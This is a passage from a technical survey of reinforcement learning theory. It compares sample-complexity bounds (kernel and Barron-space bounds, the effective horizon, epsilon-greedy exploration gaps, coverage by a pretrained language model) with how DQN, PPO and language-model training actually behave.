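The K^(3/4) bound does not use optimism, and it is useless when the number of actions is infinite. Long and Han show why optimistic estimates require so many samples for the ReLU kernel. Suppose a learner observes the exact values, at N inputs, of a function with RKHS norm at most 1, and must produce an estimate that is never below the true value. In the worst case, the average overestimate is at least the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues after the N-th.

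The proof considers functions that are zero at all N inputs. The learner cannot tell these functions apart, so its estimate at each new input must be at least as high as the largest value any of them takes there. N observations can fix the function in at most N directions, and the remaining eigenvalues measure how large it can still be in the others. The ReLU bandit with a hidden peak was hard for a similar reason.

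For the ReLU kernel with inputs on a sphere, this sum shrinks only as fast as N^(−α/n), where α is a constant that does not depend on n. Halving it takes 2^(n/α) times as much data. If α were 2 and n were 100, that would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much. Estimates that must be accurate at every input have the same problem.

In supervised learning, by contrast, the root-mean-square error of kernel regression falls at least as fast as N^(−1/4), whatever n is. That error is averaged over the distribution that produced the data, but a new policy may lead to inputs that the data hardly cover. Optimistic algorithms address this by controlling the error everywhere, which is feasible with a few features but not with a high-dimensional kernel of low smoothness.

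**Barron space.** The NTK describes a network whose hidden units stay close to their random starting points. Barron space describes wide two-layer networks without this restriction. It contains the functions

f(x) = ∫ a(w) ReLU(⟨w, x⟩) dρ(w)

for any distribution ρ of hidden weights for which the average size of a(w) is finite. A single ReLU unit belongs to this space, because ρ can put all its weight on one vector. A kernel has to use the same distribution of hidden weights for every function, whereas Barron space is the union of the spaces for all such distributions. Long and Han note that it is much larger than an RKHS in high dimensions.

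With enough units, the average error in supervised learning again falls as N^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knows how to compute the estimate efficiently in general. Since Barron space contains the RKHS of a ReLU kernel, optimistic estimates need at least as much data for Barron space as for that RKHS.

Long, Han and E avoid worst-case errors by assuming coverage. Their learner has a simulator and a finite set of actions, and it uses fitted Q-iteration with a penalty on the norm of the estimate. The rewards and transition densities must have bounded norms in an RKHS or in Barron space. They also assume a condition similar to bounded coverability. With N samples for each of the H steps, the resulting policy is within

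Õ(H³ A^(1/4) N^(−1/4))

of optimal, regardless of the dimension of the states. For H = 20, A = 4 and ε = 1, this takes about H¹²A/ε⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ samples per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. The assumption on coverage removes the exponential dependence on n, but it also removes the problem of exploration, since the learner can sample any state it likes.

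## Which assumptions fail in deep reinforcement learning?

DQN (deep Q-network) is the standard example of deep reinforcement learning. Few of the assumptions behind the bounds hold for it, and nobody knows how to check some of the others. Volodymyr Mnih and others published the best-known version of DQN in 2015. It learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they used a single network design for 49 games, and it exceeded human-level performance on 29 of them.

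### The DQN loop

The network receives the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and returns an estimated Q-value for every action. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. With probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. This rule is called ε-greedy exploration.
2. It stores the transition in a replay buffer, which drops its oldest entries when full.
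3. After every fourth step, it draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer. It takes one gradient step to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor just below 1.
4. From time to time, it copies the network's weights into Q⁻, the target network.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, explain that replay breaks up the correlation between successive frames and that the target network stabilizes the updates. The usual training run, also used in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), lasts 50 million steps per game. It includes 12.5 million gradient steps, and the agent uses each transition about eight times on average.

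DQN also clips rewards, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and each brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row. Clipping rewards at 1 makes all bricks count the same, so a regret bound for the clipped game would not bound the loss in actual score.

| Assumption in the bounds | DQN on Atari | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
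| The next state depends only on the current state and action | Four frames show motion but can omit other information | Approximately |
| Few states, or a low dimension | Very many reachable screens | No useful bound known |
| The learner solves each regression | One gradient step per batch | No |
| Features or kernel fixed in advance | Training changes every layer | No |
| Bellman completeness | Nobody can verify it for the network | Unknown |
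| Optimism or posterior sampling | Random actions | No |
| Every episode begins with a reset | The game restarts | Yes |

### Why counting states does not help

Four frames contain 28,224 pixel values. Each can take 256 grey levels, so there are 256^28,224 possible inputs, or about 10^67,970. Nearly all of these look like static and never occur in a game. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, which limits most games to about 10^308 states.

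There are still too many reachable states for the tabular benchmark to be practical. The wall in Breakout has 18 columns of six bricks. If the player clears each column from the bottom up, the wall can take 7¹⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ forms, even without counting the ball and paddle positions. For a policy whose total reward is within 5% of the maximum, the benchmark SAH²/ε² equals 400SA. With four actions, this is 2.6 × 10¹⁸ episodes, while DQN trains for only 50 million steps.

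Even a game as simple as Pong has too many states for the finite-problem bounds to be practical. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes Pong by about five variables for the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. If each variable takes 100 values, there are 10¹⁰ states, and the benchmark for three actions is 1.2 × 10¹³ episodes. But deep agents can learn to win Pong almost perfectly in under 5 million steps. The bounds for block MDPs do not close this gap, because they still grow with the number of hidden states.

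### How far the features move

Bounds based on the neural tangent kernel require a network so wide that training hardly changes the output of any hidden unit. DQN's three convolutional layers have only 32, 64 and 64 filters.

In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) measured how much an encoder of this design changes. The agents learned with PPO, which trains a policy and a value estimate instead of a Q-function, so the results apply to DQN only by analogy. Norton trained networks from six sets of random starting weights, with the encoder either frozen or free to change. The screens were either left as they were or centred by subtracting the average screen. Each run lasted 50 million steps.

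The last column of the table gives the offset of the encoder's output in Pong at the end of training. The offset is the length of the average output vector divided by the spread of the vectors around that average. When it is large, many ReLU units in the next layer output zero for every screen and cannot learn.

| Encoder | Screens | Pong: steps to a score of 18 | Breakout: average score | Pong: final offset |
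|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Original | Not reached | 15–27 | 24–34 |
| Frozen | Centred | 3.3–4.6 million | 21–24 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Trained | Original | 2.8–4.6 million | 219–241 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Trained | Centred | 1.7–2.3 million | 226–254 | 0.28–0.37 |

In Pong, the main problem with random features was their offset, and subtracting the average screen removed most of the disadvantage. In Breakout, this subtraction hardly helped, and the trained encoder scored about ten times as much. Random features can still work with enough data. In Norton's earlier study, three Breakout agents with frozen encoders scored between 221 and 351, but they needed 400 to 853 million steps.

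A frozen encoder can fail even if the fixed-kernel picture is correct, because a very wide network also trains its early layers. The outputs of those layers barely change, but their gradients provide features that a frozen encoder lacks. The offsets are more direct evidence against the fixed-kernel picture. On the original Pong screens, the trained encoders began with the same offsets as the frozen ones, 24 to 34, and ended near 0.4. Such a large change is impossible if the encoder's outputs stay close to their initial values.

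*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of training the early layers. It studies two-layer ReLU networks on specially constructed MDPs, where every Bellman update is a quadratic function of an observation with n entries. It proves that a gradient step on all the weights changes the quadratic part of the prediction 2(n + 1) times as much as a step on the output weights alone, or 42 times as much for n = 20. A wide network with a fixed kernel gets the same benefit from its first step, so the result supports training every layer but does not show that the kernel approximation fails. The analysis follows single gradient steps towards imperfect targets, as in DQN, and does not assume that the learner solves each regression. Exploration is easy in these MDPs, because the probability density of the next observation is always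 between half and one and a half times that of a uniform distribution.

Other studies show what the changing features respond to. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that in Breakout, a random encoder mostly highlights the bricks, while a trained one focuses near the ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that during training, DQN's attention first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before results improved noticeably. Its attention later returned to the bricks, which received about 60% of it, compared with about 20% of PPO's. Changing the colour of the bricks then severely reduced DQN's performance.

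The encoder may settle early, however. In *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021) froze the encoder of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, after an initial period of training. This saved computation without reducing final performance. A fixed kernel might therefore describe later training reasonably well, but that kernel would have been learned from the data. The existing bounds use a kernel known before learning starts and do not count the episodes needed to find a better one.

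### Loss of plasticity

An infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel can fit new targets as easily late in training as at the start, because its kernel matrix for a given set of inputs never changes. Real networks often lose this ability, a problem called plasticity loss. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in DQN and Rainbow when the environment kept changing. Eventually only a tiny fraction of their units gave nonzero outputs. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that it was also pervasive in on-policy methods, which learn only from their latest policy's data. Several remedies from other settings failed there, and some did worse than no remedy.

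Results for a single, unchanging game are mixed. A common measure is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) trained PQN, a relative of DQN, on Atari for 200 million frames. Effective rank fell in the deeper convolutional layers, although fewer than 8% of the network's neurons were dead. But in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN's effective rank on a simplified version of Breakout rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128. Some of these changes may come from the data, since a better policy reaches different screens.

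The number of live units is not a reliable measure of learning either. Norton's frozen-encoder agents reached expert play in Pong with only 3 to 8 live units out of 64 in the layer after the encoder. Norton first took this number as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that centring the screens raised it to about 60 in the same game.

*AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one mechanism. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of a growing replay buffer. If the network has already minimized its error on the older data, those data contribute no gradient, and the gradient from the new episode shrinks like 1/k. Wu and colleagues therefore sample recent transitions more often, which improved several algorithms, including a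 version of DQN, on Atari games and simulated robots. The 1/k argument does not fully describe DQN, because DQN's buffer has a fixed size and the share of new data stops falling once it is full. Changes in DQN's target network also produce gradients.

The loss of the final policy provably depends on Bellman errors at the states and actions that it and the optimal policy visit. A small error on the replay buffer therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The buffer must also cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, which DQN doesn't guarantee.

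### Would a larger network satisfy Bellman completeness?

A larger network can represent the Bellman update of any given function more accurately, but adding functions to a class can also destroy completeness.

A one-dimensional example shows that this can cancel the benefit entirely. Let the state s be a number between 0 and 1, with one action, no rewards and next state 1 − |2s − 1|. The true Q-function is zero, so realizability holds for a network of any size. Take all networks with m ReLU units and a linear term. Each is a piecewise linear function with at most m bends. One of them, f, zigzags between 0 and 1 and crosses the value ½ exactly m + 1 times.

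As s goes from 0 to 1, the next state goes from 0 to 1 and back. The Bellman update of f therefore traces the zigzag forwards and then backwards, crossing ½ at 2m + 2 points. A network in the class can cross ½ at most m + 1 times, so it must differ from the update by at least ½ somewhere. This holds for every m, so the class of networks with a million units violates completeness as badly as the class with ten, although the larger class contains the exact update of every function in the smaller one.

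This is a worst case, and training may never produce such a zigzag. DQN only needs good approximations to the updates of the functions it encounters. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that larger value networks that learn from pixels sometimes perform worse than smaller ones. In *TQL* (2026), large transformers performed poorly as Q-functions because their attention collapsed onto a few inputs, and preventing the collapse improved performance. This result suggests a training problem, and neither study measured completeness.

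### Why completeness is hard to test

Completeness is hard to test when transitions are random and the data contain only one next state for each state and action. One test is to choose a network f, fit a second network g to the targets r + max f(s′, a′), and measure the remaining error. But as with GOLF's test, random transitions leave some error even when g is exactly right, and this noise is hard to distinguish from a violation of completeness.

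A simulator that can restore a saved state solves this part of the problem, because we can draw two next states independently from the same state and action and multiply the two prediction errors. On average, the product equals the squared difference between g and the exact Bellman update. For the correct prediction of *try* at step 2 of the two-state example, each error is 0.35 or −0.35 with equal probability, so the product averages zero. In a deterministic game, one sample is enough because the same state and action always lead to the same next state.

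The remaining difficulties are harder to avoid. If g is inaccurate, the class may still contain a better network that training missed because it had too little data or stopped too early. If g is accurate on the data, it may have memorized them and be wrong elsewhere. The test also covers only one f, while completeness concerns every function in the class. Repeating the test for the networks DQN produces would show whether training works on the targets computed from them, but could not establish completeness.

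### Learning without resets

The assumption of repeated episodes holds in Atari, where a new game begins whenever the old one ends, but it can fail for a robot, which may break and have no second attempt. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the first one pressed determines whether it gives a reward of 1 or nothing at every later step. If the agent doesn't know which button is which, it chooses wrongly with probability at least ½ in one of the two possible cases. In that case, its expected regret over the next T steps is at least T/2, whatever algorithm it uses. With resets, it would learn which button to press after at most one failed episode.

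Sublinear regret without resets therefore requires a condition that rules out such traps. One version is that the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Under this condition, Osband and Van Roy's analysis of posterior sampling extends to a single unbroken run. The agent samples a new model at regular intervals and follows its optimal policy, as it would at the start of an episode, but continues from its current state. If the discount factor is γ, the agent in effect plans about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For large T, its average loss per step under the prior is at most of order

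τ × D₀ × √(D(M + 1) × (log T)/T).

Here τ is the most total reward that can be lost by starting in a bad state, and D is a version of the Eluder dimension for transition probabilities. M describes how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows as the required accuracy increases. D₀ is the largest number of dimensions that the candidate next-state distributions span at any one state and action. The numbers of states and actions do not appear directly.

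The condition is strong. Without resets, Breakout would violate it, because losing the last ball would end all future rewards. An agent cannot safely check for traps by trying every action, so its designer must know in advance that there are none.

### Random exploration and practical bonuses

ε-greedy exploration takes no account of uncertainty. Many other deep methods reward entropy, which is the randomness of the agent's choices, but this also treats an action the agent has tried a million times like one it has never tried. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each action other than the current favourite has a 2.5% chance at each step. A plan that needs five particular actions of this kind in a row has a chance of about one in 100 million per attempt, and DQN trains for only 50 million steps.

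Random exploration works well enough in Breakout, because even random play hits some bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a room full of hazards to collect a key before receiving any reward, and the original DQN scored zero. The exponential lower bounds for random exploration describe this kind of failure, whatever network the agent uses. The best argument for studying idealized models is that they show which difficulties a better network cannot remove and suggest what to add to the algorithm.

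Several practical methods adapt exploration ideas from finite problems to neural networks. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and others replaced visit counts with pseudo-counts, calculated from how much a model's predicted probability of a screen rises after training on it once. They added a bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the pseudo-count, as in UCBVI, and with it DQN explored far more of Montezuma's Revenge. Bootstrapped DQN imitates posterior sampling by training ten sets of output layers and following one of them for a whole episode. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* reports that, in one version of a small test problem that requires sustained exploration, eight of ten runs found the optimal policy within 2,000 episodes.

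St-Arnaud and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel more directly. Their formula predicts how an infinitely wide network's values change during training on successive batches with a fixed target network. An optimization program then searches all feasible states and actions for those with a large predicted error, and the agent explores them. The agent learned from fewer samples than standard deep Q-learning methods, but only on a small deterministic grid. The search also requires a mathematical description of the feasible states, which we don't have for Atari screens.

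Exploration bonuses look less effective across a wider range of Atari games. In a 2020 study, Adrien Ali Taïga and others compared several bonus methods under the same conditions. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gains over ε-greedy exploration on other hard-to-explore games. On easier games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. Bonuses can therefore help when rewards are hard to find, but they can also waste time in games where random actions already find them.

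## Are there guarantees that fit deep reinforcement learning better?

In the worst case, random exploration needs exponentially many episodes, yet it works well in Breakout and many other benchmark tasks. Some researchers have therefore looked for properties of individual tasks that explain when simple methods succeed. For language models, the most important property is that the model already produces some good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

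### The effective horizon

An agent that always chooses at random in the two-state example earns 0.15 on average in *low* at step 3, so its Q-values in *low* at step 2 are 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 for *wait* and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.575 for *try*. The optimal Q-values are higher, at 0.6 and 0.65, but they also rank *try* first. The two Q-functions agree on the best action at steps 1 and 3 as well. An agent could therefore play optimally by estimating how well each action does when followed by random play, and always taking the action with the highest estimate.

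Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that this property is common. They built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, Procgen (more video games) and MiniGrid (grid worlds), and computed every state and transition, which required limiting episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of the tasks, the best actions under the random policy's Q-function are optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

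Other tasks require some lookahead. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a mountain race with two trails. The ridge trail forks, with one branch leading to the finish and the other to a chasm. The forest trail is slower and succeeds with probability ¾ whatever the runner does later. If the runner turns at random after the first choice, the ridge succeeds only half the time, so the forest looks better. But comparing all sequences of two choices shows that the ridge followed by the correct turn always succeeds. A generative model that picks the actions most often followed by success can make the same mistake, and Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining it on its own choices improves the results.

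Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, GORP (greedy over random policy), builds a plan one action at a time. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, acting at random afterwards, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least ½. If the effective horizon is E, GORP needs H²A^E steps.

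The effective horizon depends heavily on the rewards. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and four actions, only one action is right at each step, and a single mistake ends all rewards. If each right action earns 1, a right first action always gives a total of at least 1 and a wrong one gives 0. One trial per action is then enough, so k = m = 1, the effective horizon is 1, and GORP needs 80 episodes. Giving the whole total at the end makes no difference, because GORP uses only totals. But if the agent earns a reward only for getting all 20 actions right, a right first action followed by random ones succeeds on average once in 4¹⁹ attempts. The effective horizon is then close to 20, and GORP needs about 10 trillion episodes.

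For the BRIDGE tasks that PPO and DQN solved, the table compares the number of steps they needed with several bounds on that number. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the observed number. The planning window is the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

| Bound | Rank correlation: PPO, DQN | Typical error: PPO, DQN |
|---|---|---|
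| Worst case, of order HA^H | 0.24, 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰, 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Strategic exploration, SAH | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 |
| Planning window | 0.69, 0.58 | 110,000, 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 |

The bound for strategic exploration is closest in size but is a poor guide to which tasks are harder. The effective horizon ranks the tasks about as well as one algorithm's results predict the other's, and those results have a correlation of 0.77. It also predicts with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm solves a task at all. Always predicting success would be right for 61% of the tasks with PPO and 75% with DQN, so the improvement for DQN is modest.

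Bounds based on the effective horizon can still be much higher than the number of steps algorithms need in practice. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, far below the worst case of 10²⁵, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### Random transitions and different observations

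GORP memorizes a sequence of actions, so it fails when transitions are random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with regression. At each step of the plan, SQIRL follows the policy it has learned for earlier steps and acts randomly afterwards. It then trains a network to predict the total remaining reward. The observed totals are unbiased samples of the random policy's Q-function, so the regression has correct labels even before the agent has learned to act well. If k is above 1, SQIRL adds k − 1 steps of fitted Q-iteration.

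The function class has to contain the k Q-functions involved, but it does not have to be Bellman complete. Errors can grow at each step of fitted Q-iteration, but there are only k − 1 such steps instead of H. The proof also needs accuracy only on average over new data from the same distribution, which neural networks often achieve in practice. If the total reward is at most 1, the number of steps is of order

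k × 5^k × H³ × p × A^k / (Δ²ε),

up to logarithms. Here p is the pseudo-dimension, a standard measure of a function class's complexity in supervised learning, and Δ is the smallest difference between the best and next-best action after the k − 1 updates. With k = 1, Δ = 0.1, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.05 and a p of one million, this is about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps. The bound covers neural networks without assuming a low Eluder dimension, but it is still far too large to predict actual training times.

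Laidlaw and colleagues tested SQIRL on versions of the BRIDGE tasks with sticky actions, which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none that both failed. However, the researchers tried five values of k for each task and searched for the smallest m that worked, while tuning PPO and DQN only slightly. SQIRL can solve many of the same tasks, but the comparison doesn't show that it would do so without this search.

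Another limitation of the effective horizon is that it ignores what the agent observes. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on the same underlying MDPs with either images or a short list of numbers describing the state. A linear model that predicted DQN's regret from the effective horizon, two other tabular measures, the type of task and the type of observation explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models for each type of observation explained 60% for lists of numbers and 30% for images. They tested only four families of tasks and measured regret instead of the time to reach an optimal policy, so their results don't directly contradict the BRIDGE results. But they suggest that the effective horizon measures only the difficulty of exploration and misses the difficulty of learning from images.

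### When ε-greedy exploration is efficient

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm much closer to DQN. The algorithm fits Q-functions to all past data by least squares and uses ε-greedy exploration but, unlike DQN, solves every regression exactly.

The algorithm improves a poor policy only if its random actions reveal a better one. Suppose the greedy policy for a function f is worth less than some other policy π′. In a finite MDP, let c be the smallest number such that neither policy visits any state–action pair more than c times as often as ε-greedy exploration around f does. The myopic exploration gap of f is

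α = max over π′ of (value of π′ − value of the greedy policy) / √c.

Dann and colleagues prove that the algorithm uses functions with a gap of at least α in at most about H²D log(𝒩)/α² episodes, where D is the Bellman–Eluder dimension. They also construct finite MDPs in which the number of such episodes is at least of order S/α², so the dependence on α is unavoidable for this algorithm.

A grid world shows how much the rewards matter. The goal is 13 steps from the start, an episode lasts exactly 13 steps, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent again takes each non-greedy action with probability 1/40. The designer can also add "breadcrumbs", smaller rewards worth 1/26 each on the first visit.

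| Breadcrumbs | Smallest gap α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ × 40^(−13/2) | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Every two steps on the way to the goal | At least 1/26 × 1/40 | At most 1.1 million |
| On a trail to the wrong corner | ½ × 40^(−13/2) | 3 × 10²¹ |

On the helpful trail, any policy that misses a reward can be improved by changing at most two actions. On the misleading trail, the agent soon learns to collect every breadcrumb, and then finds the goal only if 13 random actions in a row are right. It therefore needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal, even though it receives frequent rewards.

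Random actions are also enough when actions have little effect on later states. If the probability of reaching any next state differs between actions by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H, then c is at most eA/ε, or about 109 in this example. A fixed ε can still add up to εH to the regret in each episode, so ε has to shrink as K grows. When actions do not affect transitions at all, the resulting regret is of order K^(2/3) instead of √K.

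Adding intermediate rewards does not always help. In potential-based reward shaping, the agent receives a bonus for moving to a promising state and loses it on leaving. The gains and losses cancel over an episode if the last state has no bonus, so in finite MDPs they cannot change α. This cancellation also leaves GORP's comparisons between actions unchanged, so shaping can change the effective horizon only if some of the added reward remains at the end. In 77 shaped MiniGrid tasks, the correlation between the changes predicted using the effective horizon and the actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

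The ε-greedy analysis doesn't use optimism, but it still relies on strong assumptions. It requires Bellman completeness, and its bound is useful only when the Bellman–Eluder dimension is low.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

At each step, a language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, so its transitions are deterministic and known. Exploring from scratch would still be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible by giving useful answers a much higher probability.

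*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* treats a whole answer as one action. The target policy maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model.

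Suppose a base model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The target policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 96%, so C is about 957. The model has to produce 1,000 answers on average to get the first correct one, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. A batch of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, 15% of batches contain a correct answer, so progress can accelerate once it begins.

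The paper proves that an algorithm that can only sample from such models needs at least on the order of min{C, e^(R/β)} samples in the worst case, where R is the largest possible reward. This lower bound is on the number of samples, so it doesn't rely on any conjecture about computational hardness. The number of answers that need grading can be much smaller. Online DPO, a common training method, grades every answer it samples, so the same lower bound applies to its grades. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs a number of samples polynomial in C, but the number of grades it needs doesn't depend on C. Needing fewer grades matters when experts grade the answers, but much less when a program does.

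The upper bound assumes that the policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a linear function of d fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer. We can partly measure coverage before training by sampling answers and checking them. If none of 3,000 answers to a question is correct, the success rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But C is a maximum over all questions, including untested ones.

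Returning to unfinished answers can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, so about one solution in 1,000 is correct. If the learner could tell after each step whether it was right, it could keep the correct part and retry only the next step, which would take about 20 single-step tries. The paper proves a related improvement. If the optimal Q-function, including the penalty, is linear in known features, the running time depends on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole answers.

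Good coverage of intermediate states is not enough without such structure. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) studies a learner that can start from states drawn from an exploratory distribution and whose policy class contains the optimal policy. Even if the distribution covers the states that every policy visits, the learner can need a number of samples exponential in H. With a stronger form of coverage, the exponent falls to order √H. For H = 100, ignoring constants, this reduces e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000). Earlier algorithms need only polynomially many samples, but they assume policy completeness, a condition similar to Bellman completeness that applies to a class of policies.

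### Rewards only at the end

A program that checks a mathematical answer usually gives one reward for the whole solution. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single reward can be enough when coverability is low. Their algorithm chooses a Q-function and a reward function together, seeking the highest starting value that still fits the observed total rewards and the transitions. It needs about CH³ log(𝒩)/ε² episodes, where C is now the coverability coefficient. This is H times GOLF's bound with a reward at every step, or 20 times in the running example.

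Fitting the reward function first and then exploring optimistically can fail no matter how many episodes the learner has. A badly fitted reward function can trap the learner in a part of the problem that provides no useful data.

In other problems, a reward at the end of each episode is far less informative than a reward at each step. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two steps, known transitions and rewards that are a fixed function of a linear combination of d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number needed is exponential in d when it sees only the total reward. This is consistent with their upper bound, because coverability can be exponentially large in such a problem.

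When transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, the reward at each step equals Q⋆ at that step minus V⋆ at the next. The learner can therefore fit the sum of these differences to the final reward without needing Bellman completeness. However, the bound does not use the base model. If the policy class can produce any text, the coverability coefficient for the first 20 tokens is already about 10⁹⁴.

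### Transformers and policy distillation

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models. In its setting, solving one part of a problem reveals the next, and the i-th part adds a reward proportional to i^(−γ), with γ above 1. A learner that always samples from the base model rarely reaches the later parts. If each part is ten times harder to reach than the one before, only one sample in a million gets past the sixth. A learner that samples from its current policy can concentrate on answers that already solve the earlier parts.

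For γ = 2 and no penalty for leaving the base model, the best possible regret per answer is of order n^(−1/5) after n rewards, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm with a transformer as its reward model achieves this rate, at which halving the regret takes 32 times as many rewards. If an algorithm samples only from the base model, its regret can fall as slowly as 1/log n. Halving the regret then means squaring the number of rewards, for example from a million to a trillion.

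The analysis avoids the Eluder dimension by assuming a reward structure in which each solved part of an answer reliably leads towards the best answer. The learner is given the smoothness of the rewards and the rate at which they shrink, and it can query the average reward of all completions of an unfinished answer. The base model picks every token at random, so the theorem does not describe the benefit of pretraining. The theorem also assumes that the learner fits the transformer and samples from the policy exactly. The paper has no experiments.

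In policy distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives a probability for each token, so the student gets feedback at every step. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound of Õ(log K) for an idealized optimistic algorithm. Logarithmic regret is possible because the Kullback–Leibler penalty makes the loss roughly proportional to the square of the estimation error. In a linear model, the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of these squares to order d log K.

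The idealized algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with the data and uses the highest value any of them gives each token. A logarithmic rate therefore requires some limit on how often these functions can still disagree, such as a low Eluder dimension. The practical algorithm replaces this maximum with an entropy bonus, which does not measure uncertainty. It improved average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.59 points over earlier distillation methods, but the experiments don't test the regret bound.

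The approaches differ in whether anyone can check their conditions before training and how closely they match the algorithms in use.

| Approach | Can we measure its condition before training? | Does it cover the algorithm in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | Only with a complete table of states and transitions | No; it covers GORP and SQIRL, whose results resemble those of PPO and DQN |
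| Myopic exploration gap | No; it depends on unknown transitions and values | Nearly, apart from exact regression |
| Coverage by the base model | Partly, by sampling and grading answers | The lower bound covers online DPO; the upper bound is for SpannerSampling |
| Outcome-only reward | No; coverability depends on every policy in the class | No; it needs an intractable optimistic search in general |
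| Hierarchical rewards | No; there is no known test for real reasoning tasks | Only an idealized version with exact fitting and sampling |
| Policy distillation | Partly; the teacher's probabilities are known, but the complexity of the reward class is not | No; the practical version omits the optimistic step |
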